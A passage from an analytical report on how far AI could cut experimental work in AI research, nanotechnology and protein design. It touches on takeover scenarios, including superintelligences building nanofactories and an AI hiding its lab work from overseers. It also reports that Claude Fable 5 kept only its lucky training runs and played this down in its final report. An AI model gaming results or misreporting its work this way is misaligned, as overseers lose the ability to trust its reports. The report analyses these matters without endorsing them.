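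This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so recent models reach a good answer much faster. The quality of the best answer models can reach has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The models also worked differently from the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to save time by combining tests this way. But Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance. The best human researchers measured this variation at the start and later ignored any smaller improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn judged the models worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything.

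They also tested how much an AI gains from thinking while it waits for experiments, by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words) or the experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty range included no gain. In another test, models tried to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from guessing that each score would match the last one and the lowest error that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict results that well can skip some experiments, but not all.

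*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find one as good as a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and seems to copy older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

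Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Fable 5 called this fishing in its notes but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report. An AI that fools itself or its supervisors like this wastes experiments, because somebody has to run them again. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training did better but still didn't match its results, so it was hard to carry out a good idea as well as to come up with one.

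The two tests conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI tested models older than Opus 5.5 and used only one human invention for comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no inventions when they had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions. Most of the more efficient attempts combined known techniques. The human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours may be too short, or the problems may not have required an invention. On the evidence so far, AI can save more than half the experimental time on problems where known methods work, but there is little sign that it can do so on problems that need a new idea.

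Models may have a separate weakness in choosing problems worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

AI research is also an unusually convenient field for reducing the number of experiments. Its experiments are computer programs, which don't require growing cells or waiting for deliveries, and scoring a result in TasteVal usually took less than ten minutes. In a laboratory where each round takes a month, the same 2.3-fold saving would cut twenty rounds from twenty months to under nine. That would be worth far more than 23 hours of chip time, but the ratio might not carry over. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, so that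 the models had to work out what counted as progress, the models' efficiency fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, but it was in the expected direction, and progress is less clearly defined in most laboratory science than it was in these tasks.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematics involves almost no waiting for experiments. In 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, states precisely where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

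The human contribution to these results can be small. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an account of Anthropic's Riemann result, in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and let Claude make the mathematical choices. The paper adds that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

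This is very strong evidence that AI can outthink people on a problem that requires only thought, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI could build a weapon. A mathematician starts with every fact a proof requires, because the proof depends only on axioms and definitions and nothing has to be measured. An engineer working with a new material has only some of the facts, and if the value used for the material's strength is wrong, even flawless reasoning from it will give a wrong answer.

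Better mathematics could still help the engineer indirectly. The crambin calculation became possible because people found a way to solve an equation they already had with less computation, and an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might find many more such methods. Each one would let computation replace some laboratory work, mostly in chemistry and materials, where the equations are known but solving them takes too much computation.

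## Molecular nanotechnology as a test of the dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares believe inventing molecular nanotechnology would mostly require thinking. Their critics expect early designs to fail in ways nobody had calculated. The field's history offers a partial test, because theorists worked for decades before anyone could do the experiments they had in mind. The first of those experiments succeeded between December 2025 and June 2026, so we can now compare some of the calculations with results.

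### Drexler's nanofactory

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would press reactive molecules together at a chosen spot so that they bonded only there. In a factory built on this principle, conveyors would bring molecular parts to tiny arms, which would join them into larger parts. Bigger arms would then join those, until the factory produced something large enough for a person to pick up, such as another factory.

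Small machines can work very fast because their parts have less distance to cover. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, can do a million times as many jobs per second. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the main figures from *Nanosystems*. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. A factory would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and production systems could double their own equipment in the same time.

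A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. If each operation places one atom, building the object in 10,000 seconds takes

(5 × 10^25) / (10^6 × 10^4) = 5 × 10^15 devices

Nobody could make five million billion devices individually, so the plan depends on devices that make more devices. One device would reach that number in about 52 doublings, which would take six days if each doubling took 10,000 seconds. If Drexler was right about the speed, almost all the delay in getting nanotechnology comes before the first working factory.

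Most of *Nanosystems* is about how a finished factory would behave. Drexler calculated how far heat would shake an arm out of position, how often a reaction would go wrong and how much energy the moving parts would waste. Only the last two of the book's sixteen chapters cover how to get from existing chemistry to the first factory.

At the US Congress's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the field in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found Drexler's ideas hard to judge because so few had been tested by experiment. It thought nobody could yet predict the error rates, speed or range of reactions that such factories would achieve. It added that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later looked into the field, noted that the committee identified no specific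 technical flaw in Drexler's calculations.

Even if all the calculations in *Nanosystems* are right, they don't establish Yudkowsky's scenario. Drexler's factories stay in one place and work from prepared materials, while Yudkowsky's machines run on sunlight and air and spread around the world. Drexler has analysed such machines in much less detail, and he told Open Philanthropy that he was less certain about tiny free-moving assemblers than about factories.

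### The argument with Smalley

The best-known attack on Drexler came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering the carbon molecules known as fullerenes. In 2001 Smalley argued that no machine could build things by placing atoms one at a time. He said the machine would need fingers to control all the neighbouring atoms too, and there wouldn't be room for that many. The fingers would also stick to the atoms.

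*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that his designs did not have the atom-gripping fingers Smalley had described. A tool would instead carry a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay together because they were already bonded to one another. Cells do something similar with enzymes and ribosomes.

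Smalley used the comparison with cells against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and water-based chemistry can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology uses. To get enzyme-like precision without water, he argued, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that no one had found in centuries.

Drexler answered that exact positioning could serve the same function as the water. A machine that holds two molecules in the right place also keeps them away from everything else they might react with. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, the designer could change the arrangement or make something else. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "very, very short".

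By the end of their debate, Drexler and Smalley mostly disagreed about how many reactions a mechanical tool could perform reliably without water. Smalley didn't believe Drexler's calculations, and nobody had done the experiments.

### Ten months of diamond

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose history the physicist known online as titotal tells in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. They planned to show that mechanosynthesis worked on diamond, build complicated structures with it, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

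One of their early papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small cage of carbon atoms, like a fragment of diamond, with germanium atoms at the corners that held the pair. At this scale a tool can hold something only by bonding to it, so once the pair had bonded to the surface, the tool had to break its own bonds with the pair to pull away.

The simulated tool was stable on its own but could react with other tools. If two tools met tip to tip, they would bond together and become useless. If one touched the side of another, it could tear off a hydrogen atom, which would block its tip. A factory using many of these tools would have to keep them apart.

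Releasing the carbon pair was also a problem. According to the calculations, the pair would bond easily to the diamond, but it was more likely to come away with the tool when the tool was pulled back. In simulations of the tool's motion, the germanium version failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper, using a more advanced simulation, found that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found suspicious. Because simulations had given the germanium tool success rates of both 20% and 100%, it needed to be tested in a physical experiment.

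Only one experimental team in the collaboration attempted mechanosynthesis. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had criticised the idea of molecular nanotechnology in a 2004 debate but thought it was worth testing. His project began in 2008. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" microscope images of the surface and had not achieved mechanosynthesis.

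The trouble was the microscope's tip, which has to end in the right few atoms to give a clear picture. On silicon, researchers can often restore a spoiled tip by pushing it gently into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's team repeatedly had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The team switched to silicon and used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, but never got to test the carbon tool.

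titotal thinks that a theorist could easily miss a problem like this, and that hardly anyone outside the specialty could predict it. At the rate of research in 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had been far too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky's own guess was that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

### The inverted microscope

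titotal could find hardly any publications on the subject after 2013 and described the research as fairly dead. In fact it had moved into a company. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on the website of the chemist Damian Allis, explains that he joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of the three papers in which CBN reported working mechanosynthesis.

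CBN's method is a variation on the scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary microscope of this kind moves a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The current changes steeply with distance, so it reveals the bumps that individual atoms make. The tip can also push atoms around. But the operator rarely knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and they may change whenever the tip touches something.

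In December 2025, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues got around this in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* by swapping the roles of the probe and the surface. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat end, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the surface opposite. Each molecule is used to image the flat end, where the building happens. All the molecules have the same structure, so the operator knows the structure of the tool. When one is used up, the operator moves to the next.

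The team prepares the probe by heating it to about 1,200 °C for five minutes, which leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. They cover the terrace with hydrogen to prevent accidental reactions. Each tool molecule has a rigid cage, three legs that grip the surface, and two carbon atoms on top, capped by a protective iodine atom. The experiment runs in a vacuum at about 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero.

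The first test was to remove a single hydrogen atom. The operator knocked off the iodine cap with a voltage, lined up the exposed carbon with the chosen atom, and turned the voltage down to zero. Then the operator pushed the two surfaces together and pulled them apart. This movement alone caused the reaction, and the hydrogen atom came away with the tool in 27 of 28 trials.

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same tool to add carbon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They first removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond. They uncapped a tool some distance away, so that the iodine would not land on the building site, and lined up its carbon pair with the gap. Then they pushed the surfaces together, separated them and took another picture. If nothing had changed,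 they tried again, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time.

Eventually the carbon pair came close enough to bond to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces moved apart, the pair's bond to the tool broke. The loose end of the pair then bonded to the other silicon atom. A fresh tool took a close-up picture to check the result.

The team drew an X with 18 carbon atoms by doing this nine times. They could also add a second pair to one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before on silicon. To measure the method's reliability, they built two such chains side by side in four steps and recorded 351 attempts at the steps.

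| Step | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair, next to that chain | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The last step was the least reliable, probably because it was the most crowded. The team repeatedly got the same wrong structure, and both of their explanations involve the new carbon bonding to the neighboring chain. Dense structures may therefore be harder to build than these yields suggest, though with only 32 attempts, the step's true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

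The third paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), shows how much the result depends on the surface and the tool. The team used the same carbon tool on silicon without the protective hydrogen, and it left its carbon on the surface in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54%. In many of the other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Because the results were so mixed, the team could plan only about five operations in a row.

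They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the legs to make a tool specifically for removing silicon. It worked in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much easier to maintain than 4 K. These results don't prove the tool is perfect, since one that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

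These results are good evidence for Drexler's side of the argument with Smalley. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publication, concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems in these systems and that no law of nature forbids the machinery. Drexler had said that a designer who got the wrong reaction could change the conditions, and CBN did that with the hydrogen and the redesigned tool. But CBN has only four reliable reactions so far: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, joining a carbon pair to silicon, and joining one carbon pair to another.

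CBN wants to sell this technology, has filed patents on it and doesn't publish its underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check the yields.

### From eighteen atoms to a factory

If one failure ruins the product, the chances multiply, as they do for a machine with many untested parts. At 93% per step,

0.93^10 ≈ 0.48

0.93^100 ≈ 0.0007

So ten steps in a row would succeed about 48% of the time, and a hundred about 0.07%. Someone who threw away every faulty product would need about 1,400 attempts, on average, to finish a single hundred-step structure.

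Repairing mistakes changes this greatly. If the builder could notice every failure, restore the site and try again, a hundred steps would take only about 108 attempts. Even if one failure in ten were beyond repair, the builder would finish a hundred-step structure about 47% of the time. CBN already checks each step with an image, and Blue and colleagues were able to remove a stray silicon atom left on the surface by an earlier operation. They have not shown that they can repair most kinds of mistake.

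One of the arms in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and Rintamaki warns that even this design is not well understood. Placing the atoms in pairs would take two million steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, the builder would need a failure rate of about one in three million per step, about 200,000 times lower than CBN's 7%. The job would take almost four years at one pair a minute, or two seconds at the speed Drexler calculated for his own devices.

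A self-copying factory would also have to make or reload its own tools and build its motors, computers and conveyors. Each of CBN's tools works only once, and chemists make them by ordinary methods. Rintamaki divides the route into five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object big enough to see. CBN has reached the first, and its four-atom chains are perhaps a start on the second, though they lie across the surface.

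Needing cold and a vacuum may be less of a problem for a factory than for Yudkowsky's machines. Biostasis points out that manufacturers make computer chips in vacuum chambers, but the chips work outside them. A machine that copies itself in the open air, however, has to do its chemistry there. Cowie and colleagues think their structures last for days or weeks partly because there is nothing nearby for them to react with. Air contains oxygen and water, which would react with an uncapped tool at once.

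### What the theory got right

CBN's carbon structures came forty years after Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Future Timeline (2026) quotes Allis, a co-author of the carbon paper, saying that he had worked on the theory for over 22 years before he could report an experiment. Theorists had proposed moving a pair of carbon atoms with a cage containing germanium, and they were right about something important, since a tool of that general kind works.

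Their calculations were much less useful when two outcomes were nearly equal. When CBN's tool pulls away from the silicon, either the carbon–germanium bond above the carbon pair or the carbon–silicon bond below it has to break. Using small model molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the carbon–germanium bond and 5.139 for the carbon–silicon bond. (An electronvolt is a unit of energy convenient for single bonds.) Based on these figures, the carbon should, if anything, come away with the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always stayed on the silicon.

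The two figures differ by about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, and common versions of density functional theory can easily be wrong by more than that. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did lead to the right product, but CBN published it together with the experiment, so nobody could have relied on it to predict the result.

The silicon-removing tool was a safer design. Blue and colleagues calculated that replacing germanium with carbon would give the tool a stronger bond with the carbon pair, at 5.488 electronvolts, about 0.3 more than the carbon–silicon bond. They therefore expected the carbon to stay on the tool, and it did in all 163 attempts. This supports the argument that a clever designer can avoid many experiments by choosing designs with a wide margin for error. But the designer needs to find such a design for each of a factory's many steps.

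Neither kind of calculation would have helped Moriarty, whose project got stuck on repairing tips. A superintelligence might have foreseen that problem by reading what experimenters wrote about diamond, or it might have chosen silicon from the start. titotal suggested that simulating silicon as well as diamond might have led to something an experimenter could use.

The forty years are poor evidence that mechanosynthesis needed forty years of tests, because for most of that time hardly anyone was testing it. The collaboration had one experimental team, while the carbon paper alone has more than forty authors. Some of the method's ingredients were also old. Researchers were already removing selected hydrogen atoms from silicon in the 1990s, and a much better thinker might have thought of the inverted microscope then.

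CBN's own progress may be a better guide, although it is hard to interpret. Eight years passed between the sale of the company in 2017 and its first paper on the inverted microscope. Some of that time must have gone to failed experiments; Barrera and colleagues, for instance, tried several other ways of preparing the probe before they settled on heating it. But a company may delay publication to protect its patents, so eight years is only a rough upper limit on how long the work took.

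The episode also shows the risk of relying on published research to anticipate such a technology. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a close observer was very unlikely to be surprised by dangerous progress, unless it came from a secret project. In 2023 titotal looked carefully and missed CBN, a company about two years from publishing its first success. CBN had patents and wasn't especially secret, so an AI that wanted to hide its work could probably be harder to detect.

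### A million superintelligences

Kokotajlo replied to titotal's study on the day it appeared. He accepted that ordinary human science probably would not produce nanofactories soon, but he thought the question that mattered was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years or less. If they needed ten years, he thought, they would probably have better ways of taking over.

The two agreed that a galaxy of superintelligences could almost certainly build a nanofactory in a million years if physics allows one. They disagreed about whether diamond would work and about what could be done in a few years.

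| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying, diamond-like nanofactory possible in principle? | 80% | 0–10% |
| Is something better than ordinary life possible in some material? | 95%, and dramatically better | Over 95%, but perhaps not much better |
| Could a million superintelligences build one in a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

titotal's low figure for diamond reflects the number of things that have to work. One impossible step is enough to stop a diamond factory, and the simulations had already turned up several candidates. Kokotajlo gave only a 5% chance that the superintelligences' factory would consist of diamond-like material, since something easier would probably be good enough.

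He argued for 50% on the grounds that nobody knows how much research a nanofactory needs, so we should spread our guesses over a very wide range. Suppose it needs between ten and a billion times as much research as people have done so far, with each factor of ten equally likely. That range contains eight factors of ten. A programme that did 10,000 times as much research as people have done so far would cover three of them, giving it a 3/8 chance of success, or about 38%.

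This is a sensible way to think about something nobody knows, but it treats research as a single quantity. A million superintelligences could easily do 10,000 times as much thinking as all the nanotechnologists in history, but they could not fit 10,000 times as many rounds of research into a few years if each round has to wait for the one before.

titotal did expect experiments to be the bottleneck, at least for an AI working in secret. If it hired people to work in laboratories, it would have to go at their pace. If it wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to build one, and that would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that the people would only be acting as the AI's hands and needn't slow it down to a human pace. With an obedient nation to help, he thought the superintelligences might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years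 at most.

titotal doubted that they would have an obedient nation. Some of its people would surely warn others about the plan, and some of the superintelligences, which would presumably have different goals, might betray the rest. Kokotajlo said that he wasn't assuming secrecy, though he agreed that secrecy would make the job harder. He also admitted that his 50% was a wild guess, and said that titotal's numbers were no better founded.

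CBN's results strengthen Kokotajlo's side of this argument a little. In 2023 titotal wrote that placing even one carbon pair had proved too hard, and people have since done it hundreds of times, though on silicon. One can also easily imagine an AI running a thousand such microscopes day and night. The results have much less bearing on the 60-year estimate, which was for complete factories.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice by mechanosynthesis. Another commenter pointed out that much of diamond's advantage is its stiffness, which lets a machine place molecules exactly. Softer machines would work more like living cells, with parts that drift, steps that often fail and a system of repairs, and they might be no easier to design.

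### The protein route

Drexler prefers to start with soft machines. In 1981 he proposed that scientists learn to design proteins, use them to build simple molecular machinery, and use that to build better machinery. Progress in protein design was then disappointing for about forty years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an article on his site AI Prospects, Drexler argues that AlphaFold and newer AI systems for protein design have removed this obstacle.

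Specialists disagree about whether this is the best way to begin. Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that he was more enthusiastic about microscopes. The physicist Richard Jones favoured biological materials, but doubted that anyone could get from soft machines to hard ones. titotal doesn't see how proteins would solve the chemical problems, since a wobbly protein arm would be worse than a microscope at holding a tool still and wouldn't stop two tools from bonding to each other.

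Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given agreement on how to develop it and a lot of funding. The other three specialists expected it to take longer.

In his article, Drexler says that the chain of developments "remains long" and will go through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace. That would favor the fast-conversion view, but the generations have to come one after another because each has to work before anyone can use it to build the next.

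Drexler also thinks advanced nanotechnology matters less than it seems. He expects more ordinary progress in robotics, production and automated research to have broadly similar implications, and he calls physical technologies secondary to AI itself. If he is right, an AI could gain much of the power people associate with nanotechnology before anyone builds a nanofactory.

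## How much laboratory work AI has removed from biology

Drexler expects the speed of design to determine how fast the protein route to nanotechnology advances. AI already does much of the design in ordinary protein research, so we can see there how much work is left once design is fast.

### The design-build-test cycle

Most drugs attach to a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, and change what it does. A researcher who wants a new protein drug often starts by designing a binder, a protein that will attach to the target molecule. She orders DNA that encodes the design, uses cells or cell extracts to make the protein, and measures whether it attaches. If it doesn't, she uses the result to improve the next design. Biologists call this the design-build-test cycle. The times in the table below are rough, and the last three rows show what a binder has to go through before it becomes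 a drug.

| Step | Typical time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Design a binder on a computer | Weeks or months for experts, a day or two for recent AI agents | A choice of target |
| Order DNA and make the protein | One to four weeks | A finished design |
| Measure whether it binds | Hours to days | Enough of the protein |
| Test its effect on living cells | Days to weeks | A binder |
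| Test it in animals | Months or longer | A good result in cells |
| Test it in people | Years | Evidence that it is safe enough to try |

A laboratory can take hundreds of designs through the first few steps at the same time, but each design has to go through the steps in order.

AI has shortened the first step, design, the most. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, reported that its researchers used a new protein model to search for proteins that bind to five targets in days instead of several months. Suppose design used to take 60 days, and making and measuring the proteins takes 21. Cutting design to two days shortens the cycle from 81 days to 23, making it about three and a half times faster. Eliminating design entirely would save only another two days.

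### Eleven per cent

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that usually requires specialised biology models. GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small binders to five human proteins, and the laboratory company Onava made and tested 322 of them. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of them (10.9%) bound, including at least one for each target.

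Specialised models still did part of the work. One chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others picked which candidates to test. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) noted in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a higher success rate of 19%. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough.

An 11% success rate is already very useful. If each design has an 11% chance of binding and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 26 designs binds is

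1 − 0.89^26 ≈ 0.95

If the success rate p is fairly small, a laboratory needs to test about 3/p designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a rate of one in a thousand, it needs about 3,000, which would take almost six years if it can test 30 designs every three weeks. If it needed only 26, it could test them all in one round. Better design can therefore remove whole rounds of work, at least for a laboratory with limited capacity.

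The outcomes were not independent, however. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, and the other four had eight, five, three and one. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from 28% to under 2%. At those rates, testing 26 designs would almost certainly produce a binder for the easiest target but would have only about a one in three chance for the hardest, which would need about 190 designs for a 95% chance.

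### A larger test

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a bigger experiment at Anthropic. Two of the company's models received long instructions on how experts run a design project, but no advice about any particular target. They read about each target, chose where the designed protein should attach to it, installed the specialised design programs and ranked their best 30 designs. Each project took 24 to 48 hours. Two outside laboratories made and measured the designs without knowing which model had produced them.

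Of the 1,320 designs with usable results, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 entries in an open competition. Claude's reading material included the competition's results, which the competitors could not have had. Earlier projects had tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, but newer methods had reduced that to tens or hundreds before Claude began.

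Claude did this without any laboratory feedback, so every binder came from its first attempt. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that enough work beforehand can reduce the number of experiments needed. But experimenters had already studied most of the targets extensively, which gave the models a lot to work from.

Success again depended heavily on the target, with 72 of 90 designs binding to one protein and none of 90 binding to another. Shanehsazzadeh's data also show that assuming designs succeed or fail independently can badly overestimate the chance of finding a binder. Across 41 sets of 30 designs, 44% of the five designs that Claude ranked highest in each set bound. If outcomes were independent, testing those five would find at least one binder about 94% of the time, but it did so in only 27 of the 41 sets (66%).

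The programs that Claude used to check its designs gave little warning of the failures. Their confidence scores were almost as high for the protein that no design bound as for targets that worked well. Claude could have spent another week improving those designs against the same scores without finding out that they would fail. A sixteenth target clumped together during testing, so neither laboratory could get a usable result from the 120 designs for it.

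### From a binder to a drug

Binding is a convenient goal because it involves two molecules and a laboratory can measure it quickly. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body, avoid affecting anything else, and have a useful effect once it binds to its target. Neither company tested whether its designs had such an effect. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures on potency or toxicity.

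Even a closely related goal can be much harder. Drug developers usually test a new drug in animals before people, which is more informative if the drug also attaches to the animal's version of the target. In Anthropic's experiment, the laboratories tested 233 binders against the mouse version of their target, and 130 attached. But for one of the targets, only 2 of 36 did, and both attached weakly. Shanehsazzadeh counted the differences between the mouse and human proteins at the spot where the binder attaches, and the count did not predict which binders would attach to the mouse protein.

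A living organism is harder still to design, because thousands of different molecules have to work together while it grows and copies itself. So the 27% success rate for small binders is weak evidence about how many attempts a new organism would take.

### Laboratories run by machines

An AI that still has to do experiments might do them faster with robots. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes such laboratories working on catalysts, new materials and proteins. It warns that their software needs to be more reliable than a chatbot, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

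The largest recent demonstration in biology began in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The companies wanted to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells, which is done by mixing the cell's protein-making machinery with other ingredients. They tested this with a protein that glows green, so the robots could measure how much of it each mixture had made.

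The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*. The project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the best mixture cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous record and produced 27% more protein per litre.

GPT-5 took about an hour each round to analyse the results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The six-round project lasted two months, or about ten days a round, according to the magazine, and six months according to R&D World. Even on the shorter figure, the AI's thinking took up less than half of one per cent of the time, so a faster AI running the same six rounds would have finished at most about six hours sooner.

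A better thinker might have needed fewer than six rounds. Some of the ten days may also have gone on deliveries and repairs that a better-organised laboratory could avoid. The project had no comparison group of human scientists with the same robots, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 and how much from being able to test 36,000 mixtures. At one point GPT-5 included so many ingredients that its recipe required a negative amount of water. The laboratory's staff noticed and ran the experiment at a slightly larger volume.

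Rounds can be much shorter when the test is quick. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes a robot that mixed dyes until they absorbed light in a chosen pattern. It ran six projects of 48 rounds each in a little more than 24 hours in total, or roughly five minutes a round. A language model reached the goal in fewer rounds than a standard optimisation program. Each round it avoided saved about five minutes, compared with the ten days that skipping a round would have saved Ginkgo on Scientific American's figures.

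Ginkgo also chose a fast kind of biology, making proteins without cells. Its co-founder Reshma Shetty told Scientific American that this is one of the fastest methods, partly because nobody has to wait for cells to grow. Robots can work all night and handle thousands of samples, but they can't make slow-growing cells divide sooner.

Robotic laboratories also take time to build. Ginkgo is building one with 97 robots for the US Department of Energy, which expects it to be running by 2030. In the meantime, an AI can use laboratories that already exist. In March 2026, Ginkgo began letting researchers anywhere send experiments to its robots, starting at $39 a run. The delay in building new laboratories therefore matters mostly to an AI that needs more capacity than it can rent, or needs to keep its work secret from the people who run the machines.

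### Instructions for beginners

People still do most laboratory work by hand, so an AI without suitable robots would have to tell people what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI instructions help beginners. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to complete five general tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and keeping human cells alive.

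The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the best AI models available in the summer of 2025 and 76 to use only the ordinary internet. Neither group was taught how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, on average about six days earlier than the others, of whom 55.3% succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely.

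So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, so they greatly overestimated either how much the models would help or how capable the beginners were.

AI helped beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, people may know what to do and still be unable to do it, or they may not recognise a bad answer from the AI. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because people can copy a technique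 more easily after watching someone do it.

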